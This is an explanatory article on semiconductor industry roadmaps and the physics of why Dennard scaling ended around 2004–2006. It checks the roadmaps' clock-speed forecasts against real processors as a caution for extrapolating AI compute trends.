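# Semiconductor Roadmaps and the End of Dennard Scaling as a Precedent for AI Compute Forecasts

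## What are Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the semiconductor roadmaps?

In semiconductor roadmaps, the chip industry sets out what its products and factories will have to achieve up to 15 years ahead. American companies and laboratories produced the first national roadmap in 1992. An international group took over in 1998, and a successor body has continued the work since 2016. The roadmaps rest on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Dennard scaling, a related rule about speed and heat, held for about three decades but failed in the mid-2000s, even though transistors kept shrinking. Roadmaps published before that failure assumed that processors would keep getting faster. The roadmaps are a rare example of a long series of detailed expert forecasts that readers can now check against what happened.

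### Transistors, chips and clock cycles

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a simple logic circuit, such as one that outputs a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and enough of those circuits make a processor or a memory. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon of at most a few square centimetres, on which a manufacturer builds all the transistors and the wiring between them at once. The key step is lithography, which uses light to print the patterns. In the mid-1990s one chip held as many as 20 million transistors, according to the National Research Council's *Defining a Decade* (1997), and the leading factories worked with features of 0.35 micrometres.

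Transistors take time to switch and signals take time to cross the wires, so a processor needs a clock signal to synchronise its parts. At every tick, each stage of the circuit passes its result to the next. The interval between ticks is a clock cycle, and clock frequency is the number of cycles per second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions per second. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) put the fastest on-chip clock of that year at 1.684 GHz. At that frequency, one cycle lasts about 0.6 billionths of a second, during which light travels about 18 centimetres.

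A processor's speed depends on both its clock frequency and the number of instructions it completes per cycle. In *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a summary by members of the roadmap's working groups, Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002) multiply the two to measure performance. A chip that completes two instructions per cycle at 1 GHz is as fast as one that completes one per cycle at 2 GHz.

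### Three trends under one name

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He guessed that this would continue for another ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to yearly doubling until about 1980 and doubling roughly every two years, or 41% a year, after that. Moore extrapolated these rates from what manufacturers had achieved at an acceptable cost, and nothing in physics requires them.

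Over time, people came to use "Moore's law" for more than the number of components on a chip. The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, goes back to Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance. The 2001 roadmap, the industry's own reference work, also mixes the two. Its introduction gives Moore's law as a doubling of components every 18 months, while its glossary gives 1.5 to 2 years and adds that Moore saw processor performance double at the same pace. But there are three trends here, and they can diverge.

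One is the number of transistors per chip, which is Moore's law proper.

Individual processors also became faster at running a single sequence of instructions, and much of that gain came from higher clock speeds. Dennard scaling made it possible to raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. Dennard scaling is the rule, formulated by Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM in 1974, that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it runs faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant.

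The last is computing per dollar, or price-performance, meaning the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. The roadmaps tracked a related measure, cost per function, which is the cost of one transistor or one bit of memory. The industry had been cutting this cost by 25 to 30% a year. The usual figure of 29% follows from Moore's law. If a chip's price stays flat while its transistor count doubles every two years, the cost of each transistor falls by a factor of √2, or 29%, each year.

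Cheap transistors are only part of cheap computing, though. As a matter of arithmetic,

operations per second per dollar = transistors per dollar × operations per cycle per transistor × cycles per second.

Moore's law concerns the first factor and Dennard scaling the last. The middle factor depends on how designers use the available transistors and whether software can keep them in use. While the first and last factors rose together, there was little practical reason to distinguish them.

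### Who wrote the roadmaps, and how

A chip factory uses machines and materials from many suppliers, and a new machine from one is of little use until the others are ready. A lithography tool that prints finer lines needs masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments that work at the same scale, all in the same year. A common timetable helps each supplier aim for the right date. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the design group for the 2001 roadmap, went further in his summer school slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), writing that without such coordination the industry "cannot progress".

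The American roadmap effort began under competitive pressure from Japanese firms, which had taken over most of the market for DRAM, the standard memory chip. In 1987 the US government and 14 companies founded a research consortium, SEMATECH, to which the government and the companies as a group each contributed $100 million a year, according to *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) by Paolo Gargini, a longtime leader of the roadmaps. SEMATECH's planners held a series of roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988, according to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), a text by two SEMATECH insiders that dates from about 1995 and is also the source for the events that follow. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people together to ask whether the country could get about one chip generation ahead of schedule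 by 2000. The committee was about to disband, so it asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, to continue the work. The SIA put Gordon Moore in charge of its technology committee.

About 200 people from industry, universities and government then met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992. They split into 11 working groups, on topics such as lithography, wiring and packaging, and wrote down what each of the next five chip generations would need, through 2007. New editions of this National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) followed in 1994 and 1997. Spencer and Seidel estimated that the roadmap cost around $1 million a year, and wrote that roadmaps are out of date as soon as they are written.

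By then chipmakers and their suppliers had plants all over the world, and a purely American plan made less sense. According to Gargini's *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, the SIA invited the trade associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join in April 1998, and all four accepted. The five regions revised the 1997 tables that year and published the first full edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) in 1999. They then published a full edition in odd years and a lighter update in even years. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered: 324 from the United States, 222 from Japan, 161 from Taiwan, 68 from Europe and 64 from Korea. More than half worked for chipmakers, and the rest came mostly from equipment and materials suppliers, research consortia and universities.

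The series ended with the 2015 edition, called ITRS 2.0, which includes a volume on further shrinking, *More Moore* (2015). Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), started in 2016 under the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. According to the abstract of *Patterning roadmap* (2017), the ITRS grew mostly from the bottom up, to inform chip producers and their suppliers, whereas the IRDS starts from what chip customers expect to need.

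The older roadmaps were only partly "bottom up", because their most important numbers came from a small committee, which first drew up a summary table of headline values for each future year. *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Industry Association, 1997) describes its requirements as extensions of historic trends in memory size, logic performance and mixed-signal integration over the next 15 years. The working groups then derived their own detailed tables from the headline values, and several rounds of review followed to remove inconsistencies.

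The 2001 contributors openly described the summary table as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the working groups' tendency to become conservative. They also linked the tables so that each group could name a headline row, such as the length of a transistor's gate, as the "driver" of one of its own rows. If the headline value moved forward by a year, the dependent rows moved with it by default. This kept hundreds of numbers consistent, but an over-optimistic headline value would spread through the whole document, so agreement between chapters was weak evidence that any of them was right.

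### How to read a roadmap table

Most roadmap tables begin with a row for the node, the generation of manufacturing technology. Each node has features about 0.7 times the size of the previous node's. A transistor therefore takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), and twice as many fit on the same chip. The roadmaps measure the node by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the tightest layer of the chip. For a long time that layer was the wiring of DRAM. Companies have since chosen their own node names, which are now largely labels. In 2023, when manufacturers were selling "5 nm" and "3 nm" technology (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre), Gargini put the most advanced factories at a node of about 12 nm by the original definition.

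The table's columns are years, and its rows list the required values. The rows below come from the 2001 edition, which has a column for every year up to 2007 and for every third year after that.

| Year of production | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch (nm) | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 |
| Processor gate length (nm) | 65 | 37 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
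| Supply voltage, high-performance chips (V) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maximum power, high-performance chips (W) | 130 | 160 | 190 | 218 | 251 | 288 |
| Cost per transistor, mainstream processors (millionths of a cent) | 107 | 38 | 13.3 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 0.59 |

The 2010 column, for example, means that the leading manufacturers should be producing memory with a half-pitch of 45 nm in that year. "Production" here means that one company ships 10,000 units a month and a second follows within three months. The dates therefore describe the most advanced manufacturers, and most factories in any given year run older technology.

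In the bottom row, each three-year step multiplies the cost by about 0.355, equivalent to a cut of 29% a year. The contributors got the 2016 figure of 0.59 by extending the historical rate, which they treated as the industry's economic requirement, rather than by studying how anyone would build a transistor that cheaply. Other rows involved more engineering, but a reader can't tell from the printed number alone whether it rests mainly on engineering or on an extended trend.

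The colour of each cell shows whether manufacturers know how to reach its value. In the 2001 edition, white means that they know a solution and are already refining it, yellow that they know one, and red that nobody knows one they could manufacture. The wording has varied slightly between editions. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest described an earlier one as separating solutions that exist, solutions that engineers are pursuing, and areas with no known solution, such as the size of a DRAM cell due in 2003. The colours stayed in use after the ITRS ended, and the lithography team of the IRDS (2020) still marked its table in white and yellow. In 2001 most of the red began within five years of publication, so a large part of a 15-year table consisted of values that nobody yet knew how to reach. Whether such values count as forecasts or only as targets is disputed.

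### Why AI scenarios come in

An AI scenario is a dated account of how AI might develop over the coming years. Many of them lean on compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running AI systems, and compute has a simple accounting:

operations per second bought = dollars spent on hardware × operations per second per dollar.

The second factor is price-performance. Forecasters often extend both factors as straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth looks straight. The compute forecast is the product of the two factors, so it is also a straight line on that scale. Suppose, for illustration, that spending doubles every year and price-performance improves by 40% a year. The computing power a developer buys each year then grows about 172-fold in five years. If price-performance stays flat from the start while spending keeps doubling, it grows 32-fold.

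The cost row in the 2001 table is this kind of line, straight on a logarithmic chart. Clock frequency would have looked just as straight until a few years after Allan and colleagues wrote that it had historically doubled with each chip generation.

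## Why did Dennard scaling work, and why did it stop?

Clock frequency could climb for so long because smaller transistors ran at lower voltages, which saved enough power to offset the extra power needed for higher speeds. Much of the benefit depended on voltage, which stopped falling in the early 2000s at a little over 1 volt.

### The arithmetic of a shrink

A logic circuit uses power mainly when it switches. To turn a 0 into a 1, it puts electric charge on the gates and wires attached to its output, and to turn the 1 back into a 0 it drains that charge away. Capacitance is the amount of charge those gates and wires hold per volt. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a set of lecture slides, works out the cost of one such round trip. Half the energy turns into heat during charging and the other half during discharging, and the total is capacitance times voltage squared.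 Multiplying by the number of round trips per second gives

switching power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

In a real processor most circuits sit idle in any given cycle, so engineers also multiply by the fraction that switch. That fraction stays the same when a design shrinks, so it cancels out of the calculations below.

If the voltage and every length in the transistor, including the thickness of the insulating layer between the gate and the silicon, shrink to 0.7 of their old values, the area halves, as at every new node. (Here 0.7 is shorthand for 1/√2, and 1.4 for √2.) Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness, so it falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.7, of its old value.

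Speed takes one more step. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance. Both have fallen by the same factor, so the field is what it was before, which is why engineers also call the rule constant-field scaling. Electrons move as fast as they used to but have only 0.7 of the distance to cover. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Then

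power per transistor = 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 = 0.5.

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so power density stays the same. A chip of the same size now holds twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, so it can do 2.8 times as much switching with the same power and cooling.

In that product, the lower capacitance (0.7) and the higher frequency (1.4) cancel, so the whole power saving comes from the squared voltage. If the voltage stays the same, a smaller transistor that switches 1.4 times as often uses as much power as the old one. Since two now fit in the same space, power per unit area doubles.

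| Change per generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 (Dennard scaling) | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power density | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Power density after three generations | 1 | 8 | 2.8 |

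Dennard published fixed-voltage scaling rules three decades after his original ones. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, found the same doubling of power density per generation, or a factor of four over two generations, and called it "a severe cooling challenge". Some textbook tables show a faster rise. One on Kogge's slides has power density increasing by a factor of 2.8 per generation at fixed voltage, because a stronger field should move electrons faster and let the clock speed double. Dennard and colleagues assumed that clock speed would rise by a factor of only 1.4, because the stronger field also makes electrons less mobile and stray resistance and capacitance offset more of the gain in small transistors.

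As the right-hand column of the table shows, even if a manufacturer keeps the clock speed fixed, the new chip produces 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area as the old one if it fills the space with transistors and uses them as heavily as before. A fixed clock speed slows the rise in heat but doesn't restore Dennard scaling, so later designers also had to keep parts of their chips idle or slow.

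### How closely the industry followed the rule

Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues plotted two decades of microprocessors in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* and found that the supply voltage had stayed at 5 volts through four generations, from features of 2 micrometres in the early 1980s to 0.5 micrometres in the mid-1990s. A common voltage let new chips work in existing systems. By the table above, keeping the voltage constant should have made chips much hotter, and power did rise. But the industry had also just switched to CMOS, a circuit style that pairs complementary transistors so that almost no current flows except during switching. A CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar chip in the older style, and this one-off saving let chipmakers stay at 5 volts for about a decade.

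From the 0.5 micrometre generation on, voltage fell in proportion to feature size, at close to 10 volts per micrometre, which gives 2.5 volts at 0.25 micrometres and 1.3 volts at 0.13. Voltage and dimensions thus shrank together, as the 1974 rule requires, for about ten years. Dennard and colleagues, however, looked at high-performance technology over many generations and found that voltage had fallen only with the square root of transistor length. Kogge's slides show a rate between these two. If either Dennard's or Kogge's fit is right, power density rose with every generation even before scaling broke down.

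Designers also increased clock frequency by more than scaling alone provided. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock frequency had roughly doubled with each generation, while transistors got only about 1.4 times faster. The rest came largely from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. Together with other design choices made for speed, this raised power density about 30-fold over the period they plotted. In the review *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, the IBM researcher Taur (2002) reported that high-end processors were using 50 to 100 watts and expected that chips would very soon need expensive cooling. When voltage stopped falling, there was therefore little room for power to rise further.

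### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. If the supply voltage falls and the threshold doesn't, less current flows and the transistor slows down. Taur wanted a threshold of no more than about 0.3 of the supply voltage for fast circuits. So if the supply voltage falls with each generation, the threshold has to fall too.

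The trouble is that "off" is a matter of degree. When the gate is off, it maintains an energy barrier between the transistor's two other terminals, the source and the drain. Electrons at the source have random thermal energies, and a few of them have enough to get over the barrier anyway. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and the height of the barrier is proportional to the threshold voltage. This flow is subthreshold leakage. In symbols,

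I(off) = I₀ × 10^(−V(t) / s), with s = m × 2.3 × kT/q.

I₀ is the current at the threshold, V(t) is the threshold voltage, and s, the subthreshold swing, is the voltage change needed to alter the current tenfold. In the formula for s, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, q is the charge of an electron, and m measures how well the gate controls the barrier. The factor m equals 1 for a perfect gate, and Taur gives about 1.2 to 1.3 for real ones.

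At room temperature, a transistor's gate voltage must change by at least 60 millivolts to cut leakage by a factor of ten. This minimum, called the swing, is proportional to kT/q, which depends on temperature but not on the transistor's size or supply voltage. The swing therefore stays the same when Dennard's scheme shrinks the transistor's dimensions and operating voltages.

Leakage hardly mattered for a long time. With a threshold of 0.6 volts and the ideal subthreshold swing, the off current is ten billion times smaller than the current at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.42 volts, it is still ten million times smaller. That thousandfold increase in leakage has no noticeable effect on a chip's power consumption. But leakage keeps multiplying as the threshold falls further, and each generation also doubles the number of transistors that leak.

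Taur designed for 100 °C because processors run hot. At that temperature, lowering the threshold voltage by about 0.1 volts increases leakage tenfold. He reckoned that on a chip with 100 million transistors, each switched-off transistor could acceptably leak a few hundredths of a microampere, which requires a threshold of at least about 0.2 volts. For example, if each leaks 0.03 microamperes and the supply is 1 volt, the chip leaks 3 amperes in total, or 3 watts, which is tolerable. Three more generations of Dennard scaling at constant chip area would each multiply the threshold and supply voltages by 0.7 and double the number of transistors.

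| | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (millions) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Threshold voltage (V) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Leakage per transistor (microamperes) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Leakage power of the chip (W) | 3 | 17 | 62 | 170 |

Over the same three generations, switching power stays constant at, say, 80 watts, as Dennard scaling predicts, but by the end the chip wastes 160 watts even when idle. The example slightly understates the waste because it holds I₀ constant, whereas in Taur's formula I₀ rises as the gate insulator gets thinner.

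So engineers stopped lowering the threshold voltage, and the supply voltage stopped falling too. Taur put the minimums at about 0.2 volts for the threshold and 1 volt for the supply.

These floors are not hard physical limits. A chip can run at 0.6 volts, and designers who can accept slow circuits do go lower. But they could no longer lower the voltage and raise the speed together. Horowitz and colleagues treat the supply and threshold voltages as the result of an optimisation. A lower threshold makes a transistor faster, which allows a lower supply voltage at the same speed and so saves switching power, but it also increases leakage. Energy use is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power, and it stays less than 10% above that minimum when leakage is anywhere from 20% to 100%. On this view, designers deliberately accepted the large leakage of the newest chips, because a chip with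 less leakage would have used more power overall.

Dennard and colleagues found that high-performance chips reached this optimum at the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Past that point, lowering both voltages again would have increased the total power needed for a given speed. Like Horowitz and colleagues, they also found that if a designer does choose a lower supply voltage, the best threshold goes up. For a simple 90 nm circuit, Horowitz and colleagues calculated a best threshold of 0.18 volts at a supply of 1 volt, and 0.32 volts at a supply of 0.55 volts. A low-voltage circuit switches slowly, so it leaks for longer during each operation, and a higher threshold saves energy by reducing that leakage. But the lower supply and the higher threshold both narrow the gap between the two voltages, which makes the circuit much slower.

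Manufacturing variation made the problem worse. Dennard and colleagues wrote that the leakiest chips leaked ten times as much as the least leaky, equivalent to a variation of about 0.1 volts in threshold voltage. A manufacturer has to set the voltages so that the leakiest chips don't overheat and the slowest are still fast enough. They estimated that without this variation, chips could deliver the same performance with half the energy per operation. Memory cells on the processor also became unstable at low voltage, and shrinking them made this worse.

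Taur described several ways around the thermal limit. The swing is proportional to absolute temperature, so a refrigerated chip leaks far less. Designers can also use fast, leaky transistors only where speed matters and less leaky ones elsewhere, or cut power to idle blocks. He judged that all of these generally reduce density and add complexity. They help engineers manage leakage, and some became common, but none makes the swing shrink along with the transistor.

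### The leak through the gate, and its repair

Electrons also leaked through the insulator under the gate. Dennard scaling requires this layer to get thinner as the transistor shrinks, because a gate that is too far from the silicon loses control of the current to the drain. Taur's rule of thumb was a thickness of one twentieth to one twenty-fifth of the transistor's length. The layer was made of silicon dioxide, which forms naturally on silicon. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account by Intel engineers, reports that it went from about 100 nm thick in the 1960s to 1.2 nm, or five atoms.

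At that thickness, an electron can cross the insulator without having the energy to climb over it. The electron's position is spread out like a wave, and once the wave is wider than the insulator, the electron has some probability of being found on the far side. The current from this tunnelling grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner, and Taur pointed out that lowering the voltage barely reduces it. He assumed that a chip could tolerate about 1 ampere of tunnelling current in total, and derived a minimum thickness of 1.0 to 1.5 nm.

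Intel reached this limit almost exactly where he had predicted. Electrons began to leak through the insulator in chips made in 2001, and the leakage was about 100 times as large in chips made in 2003. Intel thinned its insulator to 1.2 nm for the 90 nm generation in 2003 and made it no thinner for the next generation, 65 nm.

For this leak there was a proper repair. What the gate needs from the insulator is capacitance, which depends on the material as well as the thickness:

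capacitance per unit area ∝ k ÷ thickness,

where k measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4. A material with a k of 20, to take a round number, could be five times as thick, 6 nm in place of 1.2, and give the gate the same grip on the current. Tunnelling through 6 nm is negligible by comparison.

Finding such a material took about a decade. Intel and other large chipmakers began looking in the mid-1990s, when they saw that the oxide would become too few atoms thick to thin any further. For the first two years of Intel's experiments, every candidate worked badly because charge got trapped in tiny gaps at the film's surface. The team solved that by building up the film one layer of atoms at a time. But with the usual silicon gates, the transistors needed too much voltage to turn on, and vibrations in the new insulators slowed the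 electrons beneath them. Metal gates fixed both problems, but the two types of transistor in a CMOS circuit each needed a different metal. Intel built its first complete transistors of this kind in 2003 and started high-volume production in the second half of 2007, at the 45 nm generation. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) called the change the first replacement of these core materials in almost 40 years.

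The thicker insulator reduced tunnelling through the gate, but it didn't let the voltage start falling again, because subthreshold leakage passes underneath the gate, from source to drain. Popular accounts often name the two leaks side by side as the limits that ended Dennard scaling, but Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2005, when tunnelling was near its worst, that subthreshold leakage was still the larger of the two in most modern devices.

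A better insulator can help a little with subthreshold leakage by improving the gate's control of the barrier, which brings m closer to 1. By Taur's formulas, the swing at room temperature is about 80 millivolts when m is 1.3 and would be 60 with a perfect gate. That improvement would allow a one-time drop in the threshold to 0.75 of its old value at equal leakage. A single generation of Dennard scaling requires a drop to 0.7, so even a perfect gate would have allowed slightly less than one more generation.

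The new insulator did allow further shrinking. Intel's 45 nm processors had more transistors than their predecessors and ran faster and cooler. But in Kogge's fits, the supply voltage falls by roughly 7% per generation after 2004, compared with about 22% before and 30% under Dennard's rule. In 2010, an IBM group that included Dennard wrote in *Practical Strategies for Power Efficient Computing Technologies* that fundamental physical limits had pushed scaling off its old path and that power had become a growing concern.

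### What Dennard and his colleagues wrote in 1974 and 1995

The people who formulated the rule already knew this physics. Critchlow (2007), a retired IBM Fellow, recalled that Dennard and two colleagues had worked out constant-field scaling "and its limitations" by mid-1970. The published version followed in 1974 as *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, which the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints in full.

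Dennard and his colleagues described the flaw that later ended Dennard scaling in their 1974 paper, but mainly as a problem for dynamic memory. They wrote that for devices operating at room temperature and above, "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". Dynamic memory stores each bit as a small packet of charge behind a transistor, and if the transistor leaks, the charge drains away and the bit is lost. The passage has no comparable warning about processors, which was reasonable at the time. A small leak doesn't make a logic circuit lose data, and thresholds were high enough to keep leakage tiny.

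By 1995 it had become a problem for processors as well. In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) set out guidelines for the next ten years, assuming that a new generation would continue to arrive every three years. The guidelines ran from 0.25 micrometre transistors at 2.5 volts down to less than 0.1 micrometres at 1 volt, and offered two paths. On the low-power path, voltage fell nearly in proportion to size, close to the 1974 rule. On the high-speed path, it fell more slowly. The paper projected chips about seven times faster than the best 0.6 micrometre chips of the day, which ran at 5 volts, but on the high-speed path power density would rise fourfold.

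They also stated that lowering threshold voltages along with the supply voltage would bring a "substantial rise in standby power" relative to active power, and that designers would have to give up some performance, change their methods, or both. But they expected both the leakage from lower thresholds and tunnelling through the gate insulator to remain fairly manageable up to 2004, the end of the period they covered.

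That was a good forecast. High-performance chips of the 90 nm generation did run at 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage did become a significant part of their power at about that point. A reader in 1995 would have learned that voltage could fall to about 1 volt over the coming decade and that leakage would get worse. But the guidelines covered only those ten years, so they didn't address what would happen to clock speeds once voltage could fall no further.

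### When did it break down?

Most sources date the end of Dennard scaling to between 2004 and 2007. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they examine.

Supply voltage gives the earliest date for the end of Dennard scaling. Horowitz and colleagues saw the voltage flatten from the 130 nm generation, which was in production by 2001, and one generation earlier for the fastest processors. Dennard and colleagues put the end at the 90 nm generation, which went into production in 2003, because leakage made further voltage cuts counterproductive there. Kogge chose 2004, when he said supply voltage and cooling reached their limits. His data on the ten fastest supercomputers show clock speeds flattening or falling from about then. But another of his slides, taken from a textbook, shows the decline in voltage slowing only from the 65 nm generation.

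Clock speeds stopped rising a little later than voltage stopped falling, because designers could accept hotter chips for a time. In late 2006 the AMD engineer Naffziger showed a chart in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* on which the rapid frequency gains of the previous decade had levelled off, and told colleagues that scaling "doesn't bail us out any more". The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates both the end of clock frequency increases and the redesign of the gate to 2007. That seems late for clock frequency, given Naffziger's chart, but it is right for the gate redesign, which introduced a new insulator.

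Dates for the end of Dennard scaling also vary somewhat because most factories trail the leaders and a plateau is visible only after a few flat years. The sensible range for comparing clock speed forecasts with what happened is 2004 to 2006, because voltage had already stalled by then and clock speeds were stalling too.

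## What clock speeds did the roadmaps predict, and what happened?

The 2001 roadmap predicted that the fastest processors would run at 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. IBM sold a 5.2 GHz mainframe processor in 2010 and a 5.5 GHz one in 2012, and no processor on general sale by 2016 was faster. The three forecasts were too high by factors of 2.2, 3.5 and 5.2. The 1999 and 2007 editions came closer, but their forecasts for the last year of their 15-year range were both too high by a factor of about 2.5.

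### Which clock, and which processors

The headline figure in the early tables is the "on-chip local clock". *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2000), the summary tables of the 2000 update, reprints the 1999 figures and defines this clock as that of "high-performance, lower volume microprocessors in localized portions of the chip". Expensive machines that few people buy are therefore a fair comparison for the forecasts. The comparisons below use the highest clock frequency of any processor put on general sale by the year in question, including the short automatic boosts of recent desktop chips.

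By that measure, versions of Intel's Pentium 4 set the record at 2.0 GHz in 2001, 3.06 GHz in 2002, 3.2 GHz in 2003 and 3.8 GHz in 2004. IBM's server and mainframe chips then held the record, with 4.7 GHz in 2007, 5.0 GHz in 2008, 5.2 GHz in 2010 and 5.5 GHz in 2012. Intel reached 5.8 GHz with a desktop chip in 2022.

This measure makes the roadmaps look more accurate than they were. Intel's fastest desktop processors peaked at about 3.9 GHz in 2010, 4.0 GHz in 2013 and 4.4 GHz in 2016. The 2001 forecasts for those years were 3.0, 4.8 and 6.5 times as high.

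### The scoreboard

The table below gives the clock speed, voltage and power figures for high-performance chips in three editions, from the first year each edition covers to the last. The figures for the 2001 edition come from *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), and those for the 2007 edition from *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007). The growth rates are averages over the whole period.

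| Edition | Years covered | Clock (GHz) | Clock growth per year | Supply voltage (V) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999–2014 | 1.25 → 13.5 | 17% | 1.8 → 0.6 | 90 → 183 |
| 2001 | 2001–2016 | 1.68 → 28.8 | 21% | 1.1 → 0.4 | 130 → 288 |
| 2007 | 2007–2022 | 4.7 → 14.3 | 8% | 1.1 → 0.65 | 189 → 198 |

The next table shows each predicted clock frequency divided by the highest frequency of any chip sold. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a ratio above 1 means it was too high.

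| Years ahead | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 ÷ 3.06 = 0.7 | 4.0 ÷ 3.8 = 1.05 | 5.9 ÷ 5.2 = 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.5 ÷ 3.8 = 0.9 | 6.7 ÷ 4.7 = 1.4 | 7.3 ÷ 5.5 = 1.3 |
| 9 | 6.0 ÷ 5.0 = 1.2 | 11.5 ÷ 5.2 = 2.2 | 9.2 ÷ 5.5 = 1.7 |
| 12 | 10.0 ÷ 5.2 = 1.9 | 19.3 ÷ 5.5 = 3.5 | 11.5 ÷ 5.5 = 2.1 |
| 15 | 13.5 ÷ 5.5 = 2.5 | 28.8 ÷ 5.5 = 5.2 | 14.3 ÷ 5.8 = 2.5 |

The 1999 edition's clock speed forecasts were too low at first. Someone revising it in 2001 would have seen processors running faster than it predicted, and the 2001 edition forecast faster growth. This change roughly doubled the error in the long-range forecasts.

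The 2001 edition's forecasts were also too low at first. It predicted 2.3 GHz for 2002, when Intel was selling 3.06 GHz chips, and 3.1 GHz for 2003, when the fastest chip ran at 3.2 GHz. Its 2004 forecast was only 5% too high. For 2005 it predicted 5.2 GHz, but the fastest chips stayed at 3.8 GHz. Processors didn't reach 5.2 GHz until 2010, and they didn't reach the 5.6 GHz forecast for 2006 until 2022. Nobody could have foreseen these errors from the forecasts' good record in 2002–2004, because all three years came before clock speeds stalled.

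The 1999 edition also has a second clock row, for signals that travel the full width of the chip. It runs from 1.2 GHz in 1999 to 3.0 GHz in 2011 and 3.6 GHz in 2014. The 2011 and 2014 figures are only about a fifth below the peak speeds of Intel's desktop chips in those years, which appears to be the closest match of any clock forecast in the tables, though mostly by luck. The row was low because long wires are slow, whereas heat held real processors to about 4 GHz. Designers were already getting around wire delay by letting a signal take several clock cycles to cross the chip, so the 2001 model dropped it.

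### How the 2001 figure was built

A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. Each stage gets one clock cycle, so the cycle has to be long enough for the slowest stage to finish. Designers can therefore raise the clock frequency in two ways, by using faster transistors or by putting less work into each stage.

Engineers measure the length of a stage in inverter delays. An inverter is the simplest logic gate, turning a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and the standard unit is the time one inverter takes to drive a load four times its own input capacitance. Then

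clock frequency = 1 ÷ (inverter delays per cycle × time per inverter delay).

The clock model in the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition System Drivers* (2001) attributes the historical doubling of clock frequency with each generation equally to faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages, a factor of about 1.4 each. A cycle lasted about 32 inverter delays at the 180 nm node and 26 at the 130 nm node. This reduction raised frequency by a factor of only 1.2, so shorter stages were already contributing less than their historical share.

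The chapter gives three pipeline-related reasons why the doubling would not continue. First, circuits can't generate a clean clock pulse with a period of less than 6 to 8 inverter delays. Second, every stage needs a storage element to hold its result until the next tick, which takes 1 to 3 inverter delays however short the stage is. An overhead of 3 delays takes up 9% of a 32-delay cycle but 19% of a 16-delay cycle. Third, some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading from the nearest memory, take 14 to 16 inverter delays, so a shorter cycle would split them across several ticks.

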